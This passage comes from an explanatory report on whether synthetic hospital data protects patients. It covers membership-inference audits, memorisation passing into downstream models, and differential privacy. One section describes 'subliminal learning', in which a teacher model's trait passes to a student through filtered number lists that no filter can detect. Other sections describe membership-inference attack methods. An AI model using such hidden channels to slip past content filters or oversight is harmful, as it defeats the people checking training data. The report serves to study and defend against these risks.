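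Limiting computation is a good reason to avoid shadow models, but it supports using faster attacks better than it supports using distance to closest record (DCR). Pathak and colleagues also use distances, but they reverse the direction and measure how far each real person is from the nearest synthetic record. They learn how these distances differ between members and non-members, then calculate each person's probability of membership. Their method runs about 200,000 times faster than shadow models.

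On MIMIC-IV hospital data, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 89% depending on the generator, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are surprisingly high for a training set of about 80,000 records, so an auditor should first check that the two halves of the data are alike. Any systematic difference between the halves would look like a membership leak.

Whether an attacker could realistically get the access that a shadow-model attack needs depends on who receives the data. An expert could reasonably discount the attack if only five researchers under contract receive the file, but it would be much harder to discount if the file were on the open web. Some leaks, such as the "Holland-Netherlands" value, take no special access to exploit. Distance to closest record (DCR) is still worth running as a first check, because a file that fails badly may be full of copies, but a pass isn't evidence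 of safety.

### Designing a better audit

A better audit measures whether an attacker can detect one person's effect on the output. *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, by Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, starts from a version of the membership inference game in which a coin flip decides whether one record goes into the training data. The auditor repeats the game many times to get a reliable estimate of the attacker's success rate.

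Each repetition requires training a new generator, so Haney and colleagues favour a shortcut that tests many records at once. The auditor invents a set of canaries (fake records), adds a random selection of them to the source records, and trains the generator once. The attacker then tries to identify which canaries were added. The shortcut can miss some attacks that the full experiment would catch.

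The choice of canaries largely determines what the audit can find. Canaries that resemble typical patients measure the average risk, so the hospital needs canaries like the transplant patient to measure his. Haney and colleagues found that attacks did much better with canaries designed to suit the dataset and the generator.

The consensus panel advises against attacking only the patients who look vulnerable, because the most exposed records are not always the ones an auditor would pick. Yao and colleagues' results support this advice. In the combination where they attacked everyone, 200 records had an AUC of at least 0.6, so a shortlist of 100 could include at most half of them. A hospital could run an attack that needs little compute on every patient, then run a more compute-intensive one on canaries, obvious outliers and anyone the first attack flags.

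The audit also needs error rates with confidence intervals. Suppose the hospital adds 100 canaries to the training data and leaves out another 100, and the attack flags 10 of the added canaries and none of the others. With 95% confidence, the attack catches between about 5% and 18% of added canaries. Its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 3%, a range too wide to show whether a flag is trustworthy. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 left-out canaries with no false alarms. These add little work, because the generator never has to train on them.

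Finding no leak in one file doesn't rule out a leak in another, so the consensus panel recommends reporting results for individual files as well as the average and spread over several, and mentions ten as a reasonable number. Ten files may still be too few to reveal a rare leak. If the generator produces a near-copy of the transplant patient's record once per 100,000 rows on average, ten files of 10,000 rows have a 37% chance of containing none. If customers can request particular kinds of patient, the auditor should make the same requests, starting with heart transplants. For generators that build records one token at a time, the hospital can directly calculate the probability of producing the transplant patient's exact record.

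### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker, with particular knowledge and targets, didn't find a leak. Haney and colleagues successfully attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, very often after the generator had scored as "safe" on standard open-source metrics.

When an attack fails against every generator, the result can be almost uninformative. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance data, describes tests by Zuo and colleagues on six financial datasets, in which membership attacks did no better than chance, both on generators with formal privacy protection and on those without it. The blog concludes that the audit reveals nothing. The unprotected generators may have been safe, but these results can't show that, because the attacks scored the same with and without protection.

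A failed attack is better evidence of privacy if the auditor first shows that the attack can work. The hospital could train a deliberately leaky generator, perhaps by repeating each canary 50 times, and check that the attack finds them. If the same attack finds none of 100 canaries in the real generator, the hospital can be 95% confident that the attack would find less than about 3% of similar records. In a hospital with 10,000 patients like the canaries, up to about 300 people could still be exposed. An expert who reports that no attack succeeded should also report how large a leak the audit could have missed.

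## What happens when a frontier model is trained on the synthetic data?

Suppose the hospital's synthetic file passes Expert Determination, and an AI company buys it to train a frontier model (one of the most capable language models of its time). The company never sees the source records, so what its model can reveal about the transplant patient should depend on what the file contains. A theorem from information theory makes this precise.

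### How much can pass down the chain?

Write *S* for the source records, *D* for the synthetic dataset and *M* for the downstream model. If the company uses only *D*, plus random choices that have nothing to do with the patients, the three form a chain, *S* → *D* → *M*. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(*S*; *M*) ≤ I(*S*; *D*)

I(*S*; *M*), the mutual information between the source records and the model, measures how much, on average, seeing the model reduces someone's uncertainty about the records. Training on a dataset can't add information about the patients that the dataset lacked.

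The same limit applies to the transplant patient's record. Let *B* be a coin flip that decides whether the hospital includes his record when it trains the generator. Then I(*B*; *M*) ≤ I(*B*; *D*), meaning the model *M* contains no more information about *B* than the synthetic dataset *D* does. Anyone who has the dataset could train the model themselves and run any attack that works on it, so every attack on the model is also an attack on the dataset. That might take an enormous amount of compute, but the inequality holds however much compute the attack takes.

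If the generator would produce any given dataset with the same probability whether or not it had trained on the transplant patient's record, both sides of the inequality are zero. The model then can't reveal whether the hospital used his record, however the company trains it on the file, even if it memorises every row. Differential privacy has a similar property, called post-processing.

But neither HIPAA test shows that a dataset has no trace of anyone. A file can pass Safe Harbor even if one row gives the transplant patient's age, area, disorder and operation. The downstream model can then memorise all four details, as the generator did, without violating the inequality.

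The inequality also limits only the amount of information, not how many people can reach it. Anyone can query a public chatbot, including people who were not anticipated recipients of the file.

### Other routes into the model

The chain assumes that the company learns about the patients only through the file. Frontier developers train on a large part of the public web, so this assumption often fails for people whose illnesses appear online. The developer may have trained the model on the transplant patient's fundraising page. Or he may have pasted his discharge letter into a chatbot and allowed its developer to train on his conversations. In either case, the model could reveal his illness even if the hospital's file contained nothing about him.

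Other training data can also make the file more revealing. Let *W* be everything else the company trains on. The limit becomes I(*S*; *M* | *W*) ≤ I(*S*; *D* | *W*), where both sides measure what someone who already has *W* learns about *S*. Suppose a nameless row matches the transplant patient and also mentions depression. A reader who has only the row learns nothing about any named man. A reader who also has the fundraising page may learn that the patient has depression, and a model trained on both has the information to make the same connection. An expert who approves a file for frontier training should therefore assess what it reveals when combined with the whole web.

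The company may also receive more than a file of synthetic data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn only from text the teacher wrote, or also from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If the hospital's generator is the teacher and supplies those probabilities, what the student can learn about patients is limited only by what the generator has memorised, which may be far more than appears in any one file.

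*Leaky Students* (2026) studies a version of distillation in which the student writes its own text and the teacher gives feedback on it. The teacher can see reference answers, but the student never trains on them as fixed targets. Membership inference still worked on all five students trained on mathematics problems, even when the attacker's reference data came from a different mathematics dataset. A check of the student's training text could miss this kind of leak.

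### Does memorisation survive a second round of training?

The inequality gives an upper limit on leakage, and only experiments can show how much actually occurs. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's situation. The researchers added 100 canaries, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib", to 5,000 fictional patient records from Synthea. Some canaries appeared once and others up to 64 times. The researchers then trained two open language models on the original records, on scrubbed records, or on versions that another model had rewritten.

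To test for leakage, they gave each trained model a canary's original record, stopping just before the drug name. They then ranked the correct name against 6,300 other invented names by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows how often the correct name came first.

| What the model trained on | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Records with identifiers scrubbed | 87% | 68% |
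| Records rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B, with instructions to replace rare details | 24% | 6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5, with the same instructions | 5% | 1% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference, because it is meant to remove identifiers and a drug name isn't one. The software left at least one full date of birth in the scrubbed records, so they wouldn't have met Safe Harbor, but removing the dates would still have left the drug name.

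Ordinary rewriting helped much more than one would expect, given that the instructions were to preserve every medical fact. In the published examples, the rewritten records even kept the patient's name. Part of the improvement may arise because the test prompts the model with the original record's wording, which was not in the training data of a model trained only on rewritten records. An attacker who wrote prompts in the style of the rewritten records might recover more.

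The instructions to replace rare details protected most canaries when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, but the remaining risk was very uneven. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, the Qwen model produced one drug name in 0.5% of samples and the next most exposed name in about one in 100 billion samples. An expert who checked only the typical canary would have approved this dataset and missed the one that leaked.

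Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model to score the privacy of each rewritten record by comparing it with the original. Across different GPT rewriters and settings, the scores correlated at 0.89 with the privacy later measured in the Qwen model. This suggests that someone with the source records can find much of the leakage before training, although Safe Harbor doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

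In these experiments the rewriting model was given each record. When a hospital instead samples records from a generator, a patient's details persist only if they are memorised twice, first by the generator and then by the downstream model. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how often this happens with web text. They trained a large teacher model on a million passages and gave it the first 50 tokens of each. The teacher wrote the rest, and a student model about a ninth of its size trained on the results. They used the standard test for memorisation, which checks whether a model given 50 tokens of a passage reproduces the next 50 exactly.

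The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size that trained directly on the real passages memorised 0.17%, so learning from the teacher instead cut memorisation by more than half. About 90% of what the student memorised was text that both other models had also memorised, and such text tends to be repetitive and predictable.

The transplant patient's record is more like the 1,955 passages that the teacher memorised and the directly trained small model did not. The student memorised 50 of them, or 2.6%. That figure may be too high for a hospital's generator, because the teacher was given real opening text to continue each time. But it counts only exact 50-token matches, so it would miss a shorter description that still identified him.

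*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found the opposite effect on total memorisation in machine translation. It compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. The students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the originals. The researchers also measured how many of these reproduced translations a model could produce in full after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence. That rate was 57% higher in the students, although the teacher's translations had reproduced only 18.4% of the originals word for word.

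Nobody has explained why the two studies disagree, so a hospital can't assume that a second round of training reduces memorisation. Dankers and Raunak do report one result that is better news for unusual patients. The teacher translated some sentences well only because it had trained on them, and the students did not reproduce those sentences more often than others.

Information about membership can also pass from teacher to student without any copying. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on 5,500 private examples and students using a separate set of 5,500. Attackers who could examine only a student tried to identify the examples its teacher had trained on. Their best AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. However, the attacks exposed few individuals with much certainty. At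 a 1% false-positive rate, attacks on one family of students caught an average of about 1.8% of members. The teachers had also memorised a lot, since the best direct attacks on them had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

Detailed results from Zhang and colleagues show that for 11.35% of the samples, the student reproduced the same *number* of tokens as the teacher, and that number could be small. This is weaker than their statement that students memorise 11.35% of the samples their teachers memorise.

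In one attack in *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues train what amounts to a tiny downstream model on the synthetic text alone. The model counts short word sequences, and they check whether it assigns a canary an unusually high probability. Attacks based only on synthetic text reached AUCs of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news, where 0.5 is chance. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the generator's training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the generator itself.

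Delphi-2M, a British model of disease histories, is the best-documented case of a model trained on real health records producing artificial ones to train another model. The second version trained only on these artificial histories, but its accuracy reveals little about individuals. A pattern shared by thousands of volunteers appears thousands of times in the artificial histories, while one person's unusual history may never appear. Delphi-2M also records illnesses as broad diagnostic codes, so many rare disorders share a code with more common ones.

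Shmatko and colleagues checked privacy with a similarity comparison, which can miss a leak like the "Holland-Netherlands" value. A membership attack on the second model would be a more direct test.

### Signals that a filter can't see

Using software to delete every sensitive detail may not make the file safe, because a dataset can carry something that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

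The effect can be large but fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The rate was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions that the model had seen during training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested where the signal was by replacing every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only each number's overall frequency. In small Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect survived, compared with 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. Much of the preference in Pythia was therefore spread thinly over the whole file, where a filter that checked one row at a time could not detect it.

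Cloud and colleagues' theory depends on the student starting with the same parameters as the teacher, and they found no transfer between models that started differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker than between identical ones. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

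These experiments show that removing visible content from a dataset doesn't remove everything a student can learn from it, which is why the data-processing inequality refers to all the information in the data and not only to what a reader can see. They don't show that harmless-looking rows can carry a patient's record, because a preference for cats can affect everything the teacher writes, while the transplant patient's record affects very little of what a generator produces.

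### What do frontier developers train on?

This matters for patients only if frontier developers use synthetic data made from patients' records. Developers do use synthetic data. For example, Arcee used 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets generated using "synthetic distilled data".

Inflection published its statement because of California's Assembly Bill 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Developers must state whether the data include personal information and whether they used synthetic data, among other things. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. A health technology company that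 trained an open model on synthetic notes and offered it to the public might therefore have to post a summary.

The summaries contain little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The business news site PYMNTS compared it with Anthropic's summary and found that neither company names any dataset or source. Both summaries list user data and synthetic data as separate categories, but an outsider can't tell whether the companies made any of the synthetic data from users' conversations or hospital records.

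Some developers acknowledge that their training data may contain personal details. QuillBot, which makes writing software, warns in *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information* that its synthetic data may contain such information, although software replaces certain sensitive fields before training. Anthropic says in *How do you use personal data in model training* that it separates users' chats from their account identities before training on them. This removes the link to an email address, but if the transplant patient had described his operation and his disorder in a chat, a further filter would have to find those details. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also covers people who have never signed up for its services, because the company may process their personal data incidentally.

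OpenAI has also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under European law. It describes GPT-6 Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Subliminal learning is strongest when the student model starts as a copy of its teacher, so it would probably be weak if GPT-6 Astra trained on text from OpenAI's older models.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented the extraction of a real patient's record that a model had learned from synthetic data which passed a HIPAA test. In the experiments on second-hand memorisation, Zhao and colleagues used fictional patients, and most of the other studies used web pages, translations or general instructions.

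The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence of safety, because such a leak would be very hard to recognise. A chatbot's description of a 47-year-old man with a rare disorder and a transplant looks like an invented example. To show that it came from a real record, an investigator would need to know that the developer had trained on the hospital's file and have the source records for comparison. Developers don't name their datasets, and hospitals don't have to publish their experts' reports.

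### Repetition and dilution

Frontier training can raise or lower the risk to a patient, depending on how the company uses the file. Repeating a record in the training data raises the risk. Zhao and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b directly on the original records. The model produced a record's drug name in about 1 in 37,000 samples when the record appeared once, and in 69% of samples when it appeared 64 times. For the smaller Qwen model, the same increase in repetition raised the rate from 16% to 99%.

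A patient's record can be repeated this many times without anyone planning it. If the file already has ten versions of the transplant patient's record, a company that rephrases each row six times to get more training text will have 60. Rewording may not reduce memorisation much, because near-copies contribute almost as much to it as exact copies. Zhao and colleagues found similar privacy and performance whether they trained once on five different rewrites of each record or five times on one rewrite.

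Dilution lowers the risk. Zhao and colleagues trained on only 7,340 records, whereas a frontier model may train on trillions of tokens. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that both the larger volume of text and an early place in training would reduce the risk. If the company mixed the hospital's file into the web data at the start, the model would probably retain very little of a near-copy that appeared once. If the company kept the file for a final stage of training on medical text, the file would be part of a much smaller collection, with little or no later training to make the model forget it.

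An expert who approves the file can't know how the company will train on it unless the contract says so. A limit on rephrasing and repeated passes would be a small burden on the company and could greatly reduce the risk to the most exposed patients.

### Recall and removal

If the hospital discovers the near-copy a year later, it can ask the company to delete the file, but that does not change a model that has already trained on it. If the company has published the model's weights (its internal numbers), other people have copies that nobody can recall, and some may have trained further models from them. The downloaded copies keep whatever the model memorised, even if an expert's approval of the data expires after two years.

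Removing a record works best before training. Borkar and colleagues identified 706 passages that a student model had memorised, deleted them from its training data and trained a new student. The new student memorised only four passages, even though its teacher had trained on the originals. The first student had memorised none of those four. A company that removes one patient's record should therefore test the other patients' records again.

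Borkar and colleagues could also predict almost perfectly which passages a student model would memorise, using only how predictable each passage was to the teacher model and how far software could compress it. This would help remove repetitive text before training. The method flags predictable passages, so it probably wouldn't help the transplant patient, whose record is dangerous because it is unusual.

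A developer cannot delete a record from a trained model the way it can delete a row from a dataset. The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the record, starting from a version of the model that was not trained on it. For a frontier model, this is so expensive that no company is likely to do it for one person. Further training on other data may leave the memorised text in place, as Li and colleagues found with clinical guidelines.

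The company can instead train the model not to reveal what it has memorised. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up incidentally, even if a user asks for it. This is a sensible protection for names and addresses, but it is less likely to work for a synthetic row without a name, because little in the row indicates that it describes a real person. People who have a model's weights can also often undo such training.

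The transplant patient would also have trouble getting himself removed from the file. HIPAA's patient rights cover only PHI, and the file no longer counts as PHI. Even a willing company couldn't search the file for his name. It would first have to re-identify him by matching his real details against the rows.

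## Does differential privacy give a stronger certificate?

Removing the transplant patient from a model after training is very hard, but a hospital can train its generator so that leaving him out would have made almost no difference. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that difference. It applies to the training procedure, whereas a HIPAA test applies to a file. If the limit is tight, it is the best evidence of privacy a hospital can offer for synthetic data. Many developers use limits too loose for that, and a hospital can lose the protection through ordinary mistakes.

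### The definition

A randomised algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here *A* is the hospital's whole training procedure, including its random choices, and *A*(*D*) is the resulting generator. Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data, so *D* could be the 10,000 admissions and *D′* the same admissions without the transplant patient's. *S* can be any outcome someone might worry about. The constant e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the patient's record can make that outcome, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

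Suppose a generator trained without a patient's record would, by coincidence, put a near-copy of it in one file in a million. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, training on the record can raise that rate to at most about 2.7 files in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,981 in a million, or 1 in 335.

The US standards institute NIST published a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in 2023 (Near and Darais, 2023) and the final version, with what it describes as more precise wording, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The draft points out that differential privacy treats all information as identifying. An expert therefore doesn't have to guess which diagnoses an outsider might know, and a fundraising page that appears next year doesn't weaken the guarantee.

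δ has to be very small. Near and Darais describe an algorithm that picks one person out of *n* and publishes that person's data unaltered, which satisfies the definition if δ is greater than 1/*n*. With 10,000 patients, a δ just above 0.0001 would let the hospital publish somebody's entire chart.

### How training achieves it

The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, meaning the change to the model's internal numbers that would best improve its prediction of that record. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the model. An unusual record like the transplant patient's tends to have a large gradient. DP-SGD changes this process in two ways:

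1. *Clipping.* The software shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length *C* down to *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 40 becomes 1, and one of length 0.8 stays as it is.
2. *Noise.* The software adds up the clipped gradients and then adds random noise from a bell curve, with a spread proportional to *C*. The noise hides whether any one patient's gradient was in the total.

Training goes through the data many times, and each step can reveal a little more, so the developer uses an accounting program to calculate the total ε for the whole run. Choosing each batch at random lowers that total because the patient's record is absent from most batches.

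A simpler method for tables is to count the patients in each category, add noise to the counts, and draw synthetic patients from the noisy percentages. Counting pairs of columns together preserves some of the relationships between them. According to the NIST draft, this method produces much better data than neural networks when a table has few columns.

### Everything made from the generator

Differential privacy also covers whatever anyone later makes from the generator's output. Let *f* be any further step that doesn't use the source records, such as drawing a file and training a chatbot on it. For any set *T* of possible chatbots, the chance that *f*(*A*(*D*)) falls in *T* is the chance that *A*(*D*) is one of the generators that lead there. The definition already limits that chance. (If *f* involves random choices, the same argument works for each possible choice.)

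If a generator is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers anything later computed from the generator without going back to the patient records. This post-processing property solves several problems that HIPAA's tests leave open. A customer can draw 50 files or ask only for heart transplant patients without weakening the guarantee. The AI company can rephrase every row six times and train on the results for as long as it likes. An expert doesn't need to predict what a future model will memorise, because the guarantee already limits what that model can reveal about any patient's record.

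The limit stops applying if a later step uses the source records again. Retraining on them adds to the total ε. So does a filter that deletes synthetic rows too close to real patients' records, because it has to compare the two. A hospital could therefore void its guarantee by adding such a filter as a precaution.

The limit also covers only what the hospital's records contribute, not what a model learns from the patient's fundraising page. Similarly, when a hospital adapts an existing language model with DP-SGD, the limit doesn't cover what the model may already have memorised about people from its original training data.

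### What ε means for an attacker

Let *S* be all the results that would lead an attacker to say that the transplant patient was in the source records. The probability of *S* with his record included is then the attack's true-positive rate, and without it the false-positive rate. The definition becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the same reasoning to the attacker's misses shows that the true-positive rate also can't exceed 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ). The lower of the two limits applies.

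With δ near zero, a positive result can multiply the odds that he was a member by at most e^ε. If the odds were even beforehand, the attacker's confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The table shows the effect of different values of ε.

| ε | Highest possible confidence, starting from even odds | Highest possible confidence, starting from 1 in 100 | Most members an attack can catch at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
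|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an employer who thinks it equally likely that a man did or didn't attend the HIV clinic can become at most 73% sure either way. This is a real loss of privacy, but it leaves a lot of doubt. At ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out an almost perfect attack. An attack that catches 10% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate is impossible if ε is below about 4.6.

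Published values of ε are harder to compare than the table suggests, because developers who use Gaussian noise usually calculate privacy loss on another scale and then convert it to ε. The result depends on the δ they choose for the conversion. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10^−20.

The 2020 US census shows how misleading a converted figure can be. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts, which by itself would allow nearly perfect attacks. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, analyzed the guarantee on its original scale. They found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, it limits attackers as much as an unconverted ε of about 4.25 would. An attack at that rate could correctly identify at most about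 70% of members, which is weak protection but far better than the published ε implies. An expert should therefore ask for the original figures as well as ε.

### Why a large ε can still resist attacks

Values of 7 or 8 for ε are common in industry, and known attacks often do badly against them. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that differential privacy has to hold for the worst possible dataset and against an attacker who knows every record except the target's, while real attackers know much less.

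Lowy and colleagues analysed a weaker attacker, who knows only that the source records are a random half of some larger group. For one basic private algorithm and certain groups, an ε of 7.5 gave the same protection against this attacker as an ε of 0.1 gives against the worst-case attacker. At an ε of 7.5, the weaker attacker could correctly guess whether a person's record was used at most 52.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the worst-case attacker.

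This is encouraging for typical patients. But in the simulations, which used random numbers instead of health records, the benefit shrank as the data became more spread out and contained more outliers. The transplant patient is such an outlier. The proof also concerns simple algorithms, so a hospital can't assume that the same reduction applies to its neural network.

The evidence that a generator with ε = 8 resists attacks therefore comes from trying them, and a better attack could change the result. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack on models trained with various values of ε and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε can't be taken for granted. Adding noise probably helps, and a hospital would be wise to prefer ε = 8 to no protection. But the limit is so loose that the hospital still needs the same kind of audit as it would with no limit.

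### How a hospital can lose the protection

The most important choice after ε is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one person's data. NIST's draft gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to the same customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought one more latte, but not that they bought hundreds.

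Similarly, if the protected unit is one hospital visit and the transplant patient has had 30 follow-up visits, an ε of 1 per visit can add up to 30 for him. To protect him across all his visits, the hospital can limit how many visits each person contributes and add more noise. This reduces accuracy, so developers are tempted to choose a smaller unit and report the same low ε.

Even when the unit is the patient, other patients' records may contain information about him. His sister's chart might mention a brother with the same inherited disorder who had a heart transplant in 2023. Removing his records would leave hers in place, and under the definition, anything learned from her chart counts as information that was available without his records. Near and Darais warn that it is often unclear whose data a passage of text is, which can make a meaningful unit difficult or impossible to define.

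Privacy accounting can also miss private data used to prepare and tune the generator. Suppose the hospital trains 20 generators at ε = 1, compares each with the source records and releases the best. Adding the ε values gives a total of 20, although better accounting can reduce it. The hospital could also leak information by building its list of possible diagnoses from its own records. The rare disorder would then be on the list only because the transplant patient was treated there, much as "Holland-Netherlands" appeared in synthetic census data only when one person's record was included. Using a published list of diagnosis codes avoids this.

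Subtle software bugs can also silently remove the protection, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that even well-scrutinised privacy libraries have contained them. NIST advises organisations to use tested libraries rather than write their own. Running attacks can reveal errors, because an attack that reliably beats the theoretical limit proves that the software or the privacy accounting is wrong, although one that stays within the limit doesn't prove that both are correct.

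### Accuracy for small groups

The noise needed to hide one patient is the same whether a group contains 20 people or 20 million, so it affects small groups most. Suppose the hospital divides a total ε of 1 equally among 100 tables of counts. With the simplest method, the noise changes each count by about 100 on average. A count of 3,000 patients with high blood pressure is still useful, but a count of 20 heart transplant patients is not. More efficient methods need less noise, but they can't preserve a detailed record of a single patient while hiding whether that patient was in the data.

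For the transplant patient, good protection means that the synthetic data contain almost nothing specific to him, which also makes them less useful for studying his disorder. Ganev and De Cristofaro report the same problem with the census, where the noise distorted counts for small and minority communities more than for other communities and raised concerns about unfair funding.

### What it costs in practice

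Google's VaultGemma is an open language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) described it in *VaultGemma*, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. They reported ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (no differential privacy) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
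| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The comparison somewhat overstates how much differential privacy hurts performance, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. Still, Sinha and colleagues themselves put VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without differential privacy. The largest proportional loss was on TriviaQA, which makes sense because a model trained to depend very little on any one passage should have trouble remembering facts that appear in only a few.

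The researchers also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately. Other Gemma models reproduced some passages in the same test.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. A long document could occupy several sequences, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. Each copy counts separately and the limits add up, so the guarantee for a passage that appears seven times could be as weak as ε = 14. The guarantee also weakens for patients whose doctors paste an old history into every new note.

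Most hospitals couldn't copy this approach. VaultGemma's training used batches of about 518,000 sequences, more than 50 times the number of admissions at the example hospital. Averaging over that many sequences makes the noise relatively small, but with batches of 500, the same noise would be about a thousand times larger in the average. A hospital could adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, or it could pool its records with other hospitals'.

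Results for private text can be much worse. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested methods that replace each word in a note with a randomly chosen word of similar meaning. They used 102 intensive care notes and values of ε from 8 to 1,024. When ε was 32 or below, the rewritten notes were of little use for training software to recognise drugs and disorders. Usefulness peaked at an ε of around 512, but e^512 has 223 digits, so the formal privacy limit is meaningless there.

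Leakage of marked identifiers stayed below 10% only when a language model removed identifiers before the random replacement. At large values of ε, most of the protection therefore came from ordinary scrubbing. These methods also apply ε to individual words, so an ε of 8 in this study is a far weaker guarantee than an ε of 8 that covers all of a patient's data, although a vendor could truthfully describe both as differentially private.

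Differential privacy is nevertheless used in practice for synthetic data. Ganev and De Cristofaro list census releases in Britain and Israel, and a United Nations dataset about victims of human trafficking. They report that many deployments use an ε between 1 and 20, and that there is no agreement on what value fully addresses privacy concerns.

### Does a cluster attack get past the limit?

*When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, December 2025) reports an attack that reveals membership in the training data "even when the generator is trained with differential privacy". If that were right, either the mathematics of differential privacy or the software implementing it would have to be wrong.

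The attacker draws many synthetic rows, groups similar ones into clusters, and picks the most central row of each cluster. The researchers measure how far each central row is from the nearest real record, and count the attack as successful for every central row within a chosen distance.

This doesn't test membership. The researchers trained every generator on the full dataset, so there were no non-members to measure a false-positive rate on. They also gave no ε for the two differentially private generators, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, so the results can't be checked against a privacy limit. An actual attacker wouldn't have the real records, so they couldn't tell which central rows were close to one.

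The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives success rates below 10% for the private generators on census and bank data, with a distance threshold of 0.1. But according to the table of distances, at least 90% of PrivBayes's central rows for the census data were within 0.052 of a real record, so the success rate must have been at least 90%.

Even 90% wouldn't breach the limit. The census dataset has about 49,000 people, and the centre of a large cluster describes a very common kind of person. A row there will be close to somebody in the data, and probably just as close to many people who aren't in it. The row would also be there if any one person had been left out of the data. It most likely reflects a general pattern, like the one that lets a reader guess what a Vermonter drives, and differential privacy was never meant to hide such patterns.

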